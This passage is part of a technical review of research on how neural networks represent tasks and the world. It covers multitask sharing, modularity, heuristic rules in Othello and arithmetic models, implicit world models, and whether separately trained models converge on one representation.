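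Driscoll and colleagues also tested whether a network could reuse parts learned on earlier tasks in a new one. They trained networks on every task except the delayed opposite response, then froze all the existing connections and trained only the new task's signal. The networks learned the task quickly. Networks first trained on just two tasks, one involving reversal and the other memory, did about as well. Networks with no earlier training on reversal learned much more slowly.

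This result seems more encouraging than Park's, but the two experiments tested different kinds of learning. Driscoll and colleagues taught a new combination of familiar operations, whereas Park taught new content that familiar operations should have been able to use. Freezing the connections also limited the recurrent network to its existing dynamics. Park's fine-tuning had no such restriction, so the model could store the new cities separately.

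Recurrent networks almost ten times as large, trained without noise, still shared motifs between tasks, which suggests that limited capacity isn't the only reason for sharing. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that the sharing comes from the structure of the tasks, and perhaps partly from the training algorithm.

*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* reports a similar pattern in 20 networks trained on five kinds of choice. For four kinds, the networks used largely overlapping directions in their activity. The fifth kind required memory because its options appeared one after another, and for it the networks used directions nearly at right angles to the rest.

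These networks can use the same part for many tasks, such as a ring that stores a direction. But sharing such a part does not combine everything the network represents into one map, and the network can perform well without one.

### Tasks must depend on the same variables

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, investigated how many tasks a network must learn before it represents the variables behind them in a reusable way. They used feedforward networks, which pass information through their layers once. They generated each input by scrambling five hidden variables into a pattern with nearly 200 effective dimensions. The networks learned yes-or-no tasks, each of which divided the space of the five variables in two with a flat boundary.

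Johnston and Fusi call a representation abstract if it passes the kind of cross-condition test that Bernardi and colleagues applied to brain recordings. Classifiers trained on half the space exceeded 90% accuracy on the other half once a network had learned eight tasks. In a stricter test, which required predicting the exact value of a variable, *R*² was above 0.8 with nine tasks.

The mathematics of a simplified network suggests why. Training strengthens roughly min(*P*, *D*) dimensions of the representation, where *P* is the number of tasks and *D* is the number of variables. Two tasks about five variables produce about two strong dimensions. Ten tasks produce only about five, because their answers still depend on the same five variables. A network trained on one task can discard almost everything that the task does not require. In Park's case, by contrast, most single tasks already required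 both coordinates, and additional tasks mainly changed how those coordinates were arranged.

Training on more tasks did not help when the tasks shared no useful structure. Johnston and Fusi divided the space into cells and, for each task, randomly assigned every cell a yes or no. Networks trained only on these tasks did not develop an abstract representation of the five variables. But when networks also learned 15 ordinary tasks, the representation remained strongly abstract even with more than 45 random ones. The researchers attribute this to a structure shared by the ordinary tasks, to which the network adds a small, mostly separate component for each random task.

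The number of tasks therefore matters less than whether they depend on the same variables. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues that representations can converge when the tasks together cover the variables behind the data, even if the network has limited energy or computing resources. Park's seven tasks favour convergence because every answer depends on the same two coordinates.

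### When a network divides its work

Researchers can miss a division between tasks if they look only at individual units. In Yang's networks, clusters appeared mainly when a unit's activity could keep rising with its input. In networks with tanh units, whose activity levels off at −1 and 1, most units took part in many tasks. Driscoll and colleagues still found similar clusters in tanh networks, along directions that combined many units.

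Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested whether training on many tasks merges their representations. They chose two tasks with no computation in common: responding opposite to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. For each task, they searched for a part of the network's activity that was sufficient to perform it. They then set each part to zero in turn and measured the damage to both tasks. Their score is high when removing each part harms only the task it was found for.

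| | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units specialised for one task | 74% | 30% |
| Score when the parts are groups of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Score after rotating the activity | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Score after a more flexible linear change | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tasks in the tanh network appear completely mixed when examined unit by unit, but partly separate along other directions in activation space. Shared units are therefore poor evidence of a merged representation. However, Saha and colleagues looked for separation between unrelated tasks, so their results are weak evidence of how much related tasks share.

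They also found separate directions for grammar and meaning in language models, but they judged these directions by which sentences lay closest together, not by how removing them changed the models' answers. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that language models develop modularity, and suggests that modularity may be a general feature of intelligent systems.

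The training method can make a network separate its tasks more. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained small networks to compute five results from the same pair of numbers: *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*). In some runs, they added a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. They then estimated, to first order, how much removing each weight would change each result, and scored how concentrated the effects of important weights were on a single result. In the deepest of the three blocks of weights, the median score was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a strong one. The first block remained much less specialised.

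Pressure to use fewer connections separated the tasks' later computations here while leaving the early ones shared. Giving each result its own output units probably contributed to this separation. Specialisation did not prevent reuse, since Shi and colleagues also extracted some of the specialised parts and reconnected them to compute *a*(*a* + *b*) without retraining. It is less clear how often such pressures produce modules on their own. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* points out that two studies that penalised connections needed an additional technique before modules appeared.

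*Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* reports that recurrent networks became more modular when they learned several tasks than when they learned one. This is compatible with the convergence Park found, because he measured how a network represents a city, not how it computes the answer. A network could use one map for all seven tasks and still process the map's contents separately for each.

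The map itself could also have separate parts. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) analyses mathematically when the most efficient representation gives each variable its own neurons. This happens if the data include every combination of the variables' extreme values, even if the variables are otherwise correlated. For latitude and longitude, the data would need to include places at all four corners of the map. The neurons would then be divided by variable rather than by task, so the network could still use the same map for distances, directions and areas.

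## Can a model perform well with separate rules and no common model?

Training adjusts a network's parameters only to reduce its errors. If separate rules give the right output for everything in the training data, replacing them with one coherent model would not reduce the error further. The rules may also be easier to learn, because each can reduce the error a little as soon as it appears, while a general method may not help until all its steps work.

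A common test for world models measures the share of a program's moves that are legal, but even a program with no model at all can do well on it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe a variant of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but its move is illegal only when the column it picks is already full. On a board with 1,000 rows, its move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

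### Small rules in Othello and arithmetic

Othello-GPT, the network that learned the game from lists of moves, represents the board in a form that linear probes can read. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, presents evidence that the network works out the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) quotes one of these rules. If a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 hold discs, the network marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. This rule covers a single line, whereas a person would use one rule for captures along any line. It can also be wrong, because a disc at A4 may capture in another direction and leave this line unchanged.

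The report could not rule out that the network also has one compact algorithm. A commenter on the report thought a collection of rules might be close to the best solution available to a network with this architecture. The rules produce a representation of the board that later computations can use, so a network can compute a common variable with separate rules.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a similar mechanism in four language models, including Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. They used calculations such as 226 − 68, in which each number is a single token. Activation patching in Llama3-8B showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP blocks in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for most of the model's performance.

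Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or falls within a certain range. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one pattern of this kind.

An invented example shows how such rules can combine. Suppose a network has to add 36 and 59. One rule favours answers from 90 to 100, because 36 is a little under 40 and 59 is a little under 60. Another favours odd answers, because one number is even and the other odd. A third favours multiples of 5, because 36 is one more than a multiple of 5 and 59 is one less. If each rule gives a point to every answer it favours, the scores are:

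| Possible answer | From 90 to 100 | Odd | Multiple of 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 90 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 93 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **95** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| 96 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only 95 gets three points, although no rule alone is enough to identify it. Kumar and colleagues cite research reporting that Claude adds these same two numbers partly by using a rough rule that a number near 40 plus a number near 50 is near 92.

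In a real model, many neurons contribute to each answer, so the model can still answer correctly after losing one pattern. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on calculations that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%. Disabling neurons from several patterns that fit the same calculation reduced accuracy further. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even early in training. The rules therefore do not seem to have replaced an earlier, more general method.

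One limit of these results is that Nikankin and colleagues defined the patterns themselves. They also warn that models that read numbers one digit at a time might work differently. Only about 45% of the neurons important for an operation were unique to it, so the rules are not entirely separate for each operation.

At least one chess network uses more than rules about the current position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine at the time, represents the best future moves. In some positions, its choice of move depends on these representations.

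### A route planner with an impossible map

Vafa and colleagues tested for a coherent model more directly with taxi journeys in Manhattan. They turned pickup and drop-off points into routes on a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave the start, the destination and a list of compass directions. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. Given new pairs of starts and destinations, all three produced valid routes at least 96% of the time. The transformer trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route in 97% of cases.

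Vafa and colleagues next checked whether the transformers treated different routes to the same place alike. If two routes lead to the same intersection and the destination is the same, the same continuations are possible after both. The researchers counted a continuation as allowed if the transformer gave every turn in it a probability above 1%. The consistency score below is the share of cases in which they found no continuation that the transformer allowed after one route but not the other.

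They also tested detours. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the transformer's chosen turn with a random legal one and let the model continue from there.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Consistency | Valid routes with 10% detours | Valid routes with 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 3% | 0% |
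| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 97% |

The first two transformers nearly always chose a legal turn when following their own routes, but they rarely recovered when forced off course. The probe results didn't reveal this weakness, because the probe identified the correct intersection more than 90% of the time.

The researchers also reconstructed a street map from 6,400 routes that the random-walk transformer produced. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route required it. The map still contained streets labeled "northwest" that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. When the researchers instead used correct routes with random errors added at the transformer's error rate, the map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors do not explain the transformer's map.

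Yet this transformer coped well with detours. A network can evidently be robust with an inconsistent map, or the consistency test may be stricter than route-finding requires. The result also suggests that narrow training causes much of the fragility. The random-walk transformer had more data than the other two. But the one trained on altered street lengths was just as large and had ten times as many routes as the shortest-route one, and still failed. The variety of routes therefore probably mattered more than size.

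Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in two Othello networks. The one trained on random games did well on their consistency tests and played almost perfectly after forced moves, while the one trained on championship games did badly on both. General-purpose models had problems too. GPT-4 solved all the three-person seating puzzles in a set, but scored only 21% for consistency between different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible.

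These scores depend on the probability threshold above which a continuation counts as allowed. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) treats this as a weakness and instead tests models with adversarial sequences, which require no threshold.

### What does a network learn easily?

A second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), examined how a trained network learns a new task. A few examples never determine a task completely, so the network has to fill in the rest. Its inductive bias is its tendency towards certain kinds of solution. If the network has a common model of planetary motion, it should use that model to learn other quantities that depend on the same masses, positions and velocities.

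The inductive bias probe tests whether a network relies on a proposed model. Researchers fine-tune the network on many small, artificial tasks based on the proposed model, then check whether it gives related answers for inputs that the proposed model treats as similar. Accuracy on the original task can't test this, because a network can predict orbits either by calculating forces or by continuing familiar curves. An ordinary probe can't test it either, because it doesn't show what information the network uses.

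Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions with an *R*² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it separately on 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of the planets' true state. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

They also taught it about gravity directly. The force between a planet and its star follows Newton's law,

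*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on the true forces at 1% of the positions in our own solar system, and its predictions for the others were poor. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, they took five samples of its predictions and searched for a formula that fitted each one. One sample gave *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't involve distance at all. The other four gave four more formulas, none of them correct. For comparison, a simple method that made predictions from the nearest examples in terms of the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law in all five samples.

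Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. Their result clearly shows that the network had not learned Newton's law, but it doesn't show that the network contains five separate laws. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and a search for formulas can easily return a different one each time if the data follow no simple law.

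Three large language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also mostly did badly when they had to infer forces from ten examples per solar system. The prompt did not label the numbers as forces. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The method gives more mixed results for Othello. Vafa and colleagues randomly assigned 0 or 1 to each board position, fine-tuned a transformer on 100 examples, and tested whether it gave the same answer for different move orders that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.70, about the same as an untrained one. The Othello-trained transformer was more likely to confuse two boards if they had the same legal moves. Networks fine-tuned to reproduce the board often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

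This suggests that the networks learned only as much about the board as they needed to predict moves. But training on Othello also helped with a task that depends on every square. When the researchers trained transformers to judge which player had more discs, the one already trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. Along with its rules for legal moves, the first transformer must have learned information that was useful for another task.

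*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, attributes part of the failure with orbits to the format of the data. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave every interval its own token with a random starting vector, so at the start of training the vectors for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe could recover a position from these vectors with an *R*² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clusters. With positions represented this poorly, the model would have difficulty calculating distances, let alone forces.

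Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on ordinary numerical coordinates and added noise to the inputs so that the networks learned to correct small errors. What the networks represented then depended on how many past positions they could use:

| Best *R*² for a linear probe | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape of the orbit | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

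A network given only two positions represented the force, as in Newton's account of motion. When given 100, it represented the ellipse of the planet's orbit, as in Kepler's account, and predicted orbits more accurately. An ellipse is also a compact model of an orbit, so the lack of Newton's law does not prove that a network has only disconnected rules. The inductive bias probe tests only for the model that the researcher proposes, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge.

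Liu and colleagues' test was easier than the original because the central pull was the same in every system and the force depended only on position. They also relied on linear probes, which do not show that the network used the force.

Park's city network used one map for several tasks, but fine-tuning it on distances failed to place new cities on that map. An orbit network could likewise have an orderly model that fine-tuning on forces doesn't use. If a network fails the inductive bias probe, that is strong evidence that it doesn't readily use the proposed model when learning, but weaker evidence that it lacks the model.

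### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues argue that two networks can behave identically but be organised completely differently inside. Their example is a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and gives the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces a picture of its output for every possible input. Each hidden neuron also has one value per pixel, so the researchers could draw its activity as a picture too.

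One of their networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Users picked the ones they liked from a set of 15, and an evolutionary algorithm varied the networks that produced them, sometimes adding neurons. One line of images led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to produce the same picture by gradient descent, the standard method.

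The two networks produce pictures that look the same, but the patterns in their neurons look different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and later neurons build on it, including some that correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained network, the two sides of the picture do not match until the final layer.

Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight controlled the height of the mouth, and another made an eye wink while the rest of the picture still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in ways that matched no feature of a skull, and almost always broke its symmetry. The figures show the clearest examples from each network, but the researchers published all of them. The difference remained when they changed many weights at once in random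 directions, so it does not depend on changing weights individually.

They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate pieces do the same job, as with the two sides of the skull, and entangled because changing one thing also changes others that should be independent. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce such representations, and that large models may have them too.

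A network that draws one picture is limited evidence on this question. It never has to draw a second skull, so it gains little from a general method. The comparison also favours the evolved network, because the target was that network's own output and people had selected its ancestors. Their pictures were symmetrical long before they looked like a skull. Gradient descent may not be the main cause of the difference. In an earlier experiment, the same evolutionary algorithm produced larger networks than the originals when it had to reproduce a fixed picture without human guidance. Kumar and colleagues say that training on many skulls might lead a network to discover their common structure, but they have not tested this.

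Their evidence from large models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake. It may have acquired one method of counting or several that all work, and we can't tell which from its correct answers. Howe and Wingate's experiments with duplicate vocabularies are more direct evidence that a conventionally trained model can learn the same structure more than once, though they tested only fairly small language models.

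### Is the apparent disorder real?

In his October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that researchers have often mistaken order for disorder. His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers, including Cammarata, had taken this as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. He notes that it also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes reduce its activity.

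He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to related cases. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy".

Some of the disorder in InceptionV1 was real, but Cammarata traces it to the network's design. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After he made architectural changes that help deep networks learn, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret, even though the training data and the network's size stayed the same. If that holds more widely, messy representations in older or smaller networks may be weak evidence about newer ones.

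The figures for language models are harder to compare. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi warns that the 1.7% is not comparable with the 90% that Cammarata found in Qwen3-32B. Neel Nanda objects that Cammarata is too lenient about what counts as a single meaning. He also told Hindustan Times that a neuron with a clear meaning could play a different role in combination with others. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, gives independent support for studying neurons directly. It found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do.

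Cammarata's results give less reason to conclude that a network's representation is fractured because its neurons are confusing. They do not show that the network has one common model, because neurons that are easy to understand can still implement separate rules. For example, researchers could describe nine out of ten of the arithmetic neurons in simple terms, but found no general method of addition in the model. Cammarata also reports that larger models have narrower neurons. Narrower neurons are easier to understand, but they could implement specialised rules, parts of one shared model, or both.

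## Do separately trained models arrive at the same representation?

Many networks trained separately on different data represent what they have learned in similar ways, at least partly. There would be little reason to expect this if training assembled whatever rules happened to work. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Huh and colleagues, proposes that networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on a common statistical model of the reality behind the data, and that more capable networks are closer to it. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know objects only by their shadows on a wall. The paper treats images and text as two such shadows of the same world.

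Even complete convergence would not show that any single model is unified, since two models could contain the same collection of separate sub-models. But if a network trained only on images and one trained only on text represent the same things in similar arrangements, a single network that handles both could use one arrangement for both. Howe and Wingate's duplicated vocabularies show that training can fail to produce a shared arrangement even when one is possible.

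### The evidence from images and captions

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with different architectures, objectives and training data. They grouped the models by performance on a range of other visual tasks. The best models had similar representations, measured by how many nearest neighbours they shared, while the weaker ones varied more.

They then compared how vision models represented images from Wikipedia with how language models represented the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often the captions it represented as similar belonged to images that the vision models also represented as similar. Language models that aligned more closely with the vision models also did better on tests of common sense and school maths.

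The highest score was 0.16 out of 1, meaning that even the best pair of models shared fewer than two in ten neighbours. Chance is about 0.01, so the models still agreed far more than unrelated ones would. Huh and colleagues do not settle whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference. Some of it comes from what captions leave out, since alignment increased when the captions contained more detail. Some content also has no visual counterpart. For example, it is hard to imagine a picture that conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

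### Capacity, simplicity and an idealised world

Apart from the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues give two reasons to expect convergence. The first is that larger networks have more capacity. If one representation is best for a training objective, small networks may be unable to express it and so learn different approximations. Larger networks can get closer to it, and therefore to each other. This argument assumes that each objective has a single best representation and that these representations are similar across objectives.

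The other reason is simplicity. Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks favour simple fits and that larger networks favour them more strongly, which narrows the range of likely solutions. Without this preference, larger networks would be less likely to agree, because they can fit the same data in more ways. Kumar and colleagues give a small counterexample, in which a network trained in the ordinary way reproduced a symmetric picture of a skull but did not use the symmetry until its last layer.

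Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which convergence follows mathematically. The world is a sequence of events, and each image or sentence identifies exactly one event. A network learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. With enough data and a suitable world, its embedding *f* satisfies

*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))] + *c*,

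where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur close together and *c* is a constant. If two events occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, their dot product is log 8 (about 2.1) plus the constant. The probabilities belong to the events, so a network trained on images and one trained on text learn the same dot products. Real captions do not identify a scene exactly, and for them the argument holds only approximately at best.

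### How much of the trend is real?

Larger language models tend to be wider and deeper, which can raise their CKA scores by chance. Gröger and colleagues applied their shuffling correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for a measure based on near neighbours it stayed at about 0.85.

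The models matched on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Plato's student Aristotle, that capable models converge on the same local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the original claim, weaker because models can have the same neighbours without having the same overall geometry, but not the reverse.

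*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) raised doubts about comparing nearest neighbours too, finding that the overlap collapses on larger sets of images and captions if the number of neighbours stays fixed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes at least part of this collapse to a change of scale. In a larger set, an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the test measures finer agreement. When the set grew from 256 to 16,384 images, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap expected by chance fell faster, from about 0.04 to 0.0006, so the measured overlap rose from just over twice the chance level to about 14 times. With at least ten neighbours, scores stayed nearly constant if the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set.

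CKA differs from neighbour overlap in being both global and sensitive to the sizes of distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested these two differences separately. It used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, as a global measure without that sensitivity. It counted the links that two models shared and applied Gröger and colleagues' correction. All 204 pairs of models agreed more than expected by chance, and agreement generally rose with model size.

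You and colleagues then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that depended on how closely the two models agreed on its length. If the lengths are *d*₁ and *d*₂, after rescaling each model's distances to a common range, the weight is exp(−|log(*d*₁/*d*₂)|/*τ*). A smaller *τ* makes the test stricter:

| *τ* | Weight if one length is 10% greater | Neighbour score that remains | Spanning-tree score that remains |
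|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter test always lowers the scores, but this one also weakened their increase with model size. You et al. conclude that models converge on relations between items, both locally and globally, and much less on distances.

Shi and colleagues dispute the global part of this conclusion. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those the models shared, so comparing trees mostly repeats a nearest-neighbour test. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they matched more often in larger models.

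They also question why the CKA trend disappeared. Gröger and colleagues corrected the highest score over all pairs of layers. For CKA, the score expected by chance rises with the number of directions along which a layer's activations vary, so a few layers with unusually many such directions can set the threshold for the whole model. For example, if a small model's best score is 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large model's is 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, the corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.14, and the small model now scores higher.

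Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size in four families:

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they chose a middle or final layer in advance, the corrected trend kept its original sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. However, their own trends are fragile. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, and the trends can depend on how researchers prepare the activations. In BLOOMZ's middle layer, leaving out a step that clips extreme activations changed the CKA trend from 0.70 to −1.00 and the neighbour trend, which had survived every other correction, from 0.84 to −0.92.

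Koepke and colleagues had also reported that the original trend does not extend to newer language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that it does if the captions are good enough. The study compared 21 language models with the vision model DINOv3. The correlation between a language model's MMLU score and its alignment with DINOv3 was 0.46 for Wikipedia captions, a statistically insignificant 0.26 for short synthetic captions, and 0.66 for DOCCI, a set of detailed captions written by people. With summaries of the DOCCI captions a tenth as long, the correlation was still 0.59, so length alone does not explain the difference. Alignment had no significant correlation with scores on school maths, which suggests that it reflects knowledge of the visible world more than general ability.

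On the two datasets with human-written captions, the vision and language models reached overlaps above 0.3, higher than the overlap between the image and text halves of CLIP, a model trained specifically to match images with text. Two models of the same kind, such as two vision models, reached about 0.5. On Wikipedia captions, most of the agreement between vision and language models was in about 100 dimensions, while the language models' activations had 1,536 to 5,120. Separately trained models therefore seem to agree on a small part of what they represent.

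### A proof and its conditions

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns from pairs of inputs that belong together, such as two photographs of one scene. In its simplest form, it learns to give both members of a pair similar activations while keeping activations in general spread out. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves that such models, trained separately on different kinds of input, can learn the same representation up to a rotation. This holds if each input identifies one state of the world, the pairs link the same states in each kind of input, and the best solution is unique apart from rotation. The proof treats an image and a caption of the same state as two labels for it, so the two training problems differ only in their labels.

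Whether the representation is unique depends on how the pairs connect the states. The states form a network in which more common pairs have stronger links. The network's strongest patterns, its leading eigenvectors, give the representation. If a model can represent only *k* patterns, the representation is unique only if the *k*th pattern is clearly stronger than the next.

That condition fails if both members of every pair show exactly the same state, so the theorem needs some pairs that link different but related states. Without them, each state is linked only to itself, all patterns are equally strong, and any sufficiently spread-out arrangement of states is optimal, so two models could learn completely different arrangements. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) raises this problem in its title.

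Balestriero and LeCun's experiments show that the choice of training pairs can matter more than model size. Two parts of one caption share their author's wording, so a model trained on such pairs may use some of its dimensions to represent wording, which no image model would match. Two captions of the same scene mostly have the scene in common. Next-word prediction is like the first case, because it pairs the beginning of a text with its continuation. On the same collection of texts, a JEPA with good pairs needed 42 times fewer training samples than next-word prediction to reach the same alignment with vision. A JEPA with good pairs and 109 million parameters had an alignment score of 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, the best of the language models tested.

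These results weaken the claim that scale by itself drives convergence. They also complicate the idea that all models converge on one representation. In the theorem, the representation depends on which states the training pairs link, so two groups of models could observe the same world and still converge on different representations because their pairs link different states.

### Carrying representations from one model to another

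A stricter test than a similarity score is to learn a translation between two representations and check whether it works on new items. Researchers have learned such translations without matching examples. Balestriero and LeCun point to earlier work that found a rotation between word vectors in two languages without using any translated pairs. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a translator between different models' text embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a whole text. They did not give it any text that both models had encoded.

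Without matched pairs, the translator has to rely on structure finer than averages and covariances. Balestriero and LeCun proved that if each set of activations varies equally in all directions, these statistics cannot reveal the rotation between the sets, since every rotation leaves them unchanged. Matched pairs make the task much easier. In the ideal case, a model with *k* dimensions needs only *k* suitable pairs. Successful translation between two text models is weaker evidence of a common model of the world than successful translation between text and images. When Balestriero and LeCun matched their text encoder to images without pairs, the right label was among the top five guesses for 64% of images from 100 classes. The best earlier result with a language model was 56%, and chance is 5%.

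In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) mapped the activations of five small language models into one space. Four of the models are transformers, and the fifth, Mamba, does not use attention. The researchers reduced each model's activations to 100 dimensions and rotated all five sets towards their common average. They then took one model's activation for a new text and found the closest of 32 activations from another model. At the final layer, the closest one belonged to the same text 91% of the time in one set of texts and 93% in another, compared with 3% by chance.

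In the middle layers, this method succeeded only 26–40% of the time. Unrestricted linear maps between pairs of models succeeded 56–67% of the time, so the models represented much of the same information there, but not in arrangements that a rotation could match. Each model prepares its output in the final layer, and all five learned to predict text, so the high score there may reflect their shared task as much as any shared understanding.

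The shared space also worked poorly for mathematics. With ten candidates to choose from, accuracy was 30% for mathematical expressions, compared with 90% for commands and lists, which the researchers had not used to build the space. Accuracy was 81% for ordinary sentences full of numbers, so the difficulty seems to be symbolic notation. The test included only ten mathematical expressions, and none of the models had more than 1.7 billion parameters. Gabriel and colleagues also tried using the space to choose which model should answer a question, but always choosing the strongest model worked at least as well.

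*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) tested whether a translated direction also has the right effect. It used the J-lens, which gives a direction for each word a model might output. Across 23 language models from five families, the arrangements of these directions had an average CKA of 0.78 in late layers. The output vectors for the same words, which involve none of the middle layers, had a CKA of 0.64, so the models' vocabularies account for much of the agreement.

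The researchers then fitted a rotation between two language models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Adding the first model's direction for a word, once rotated, to the second model changed the probabilities of other words in much the same way as adding the second model's own direction for that word. The correlation between the two sets of changes was 0.72 in late layers, compared with 0.78 for the best linear map.

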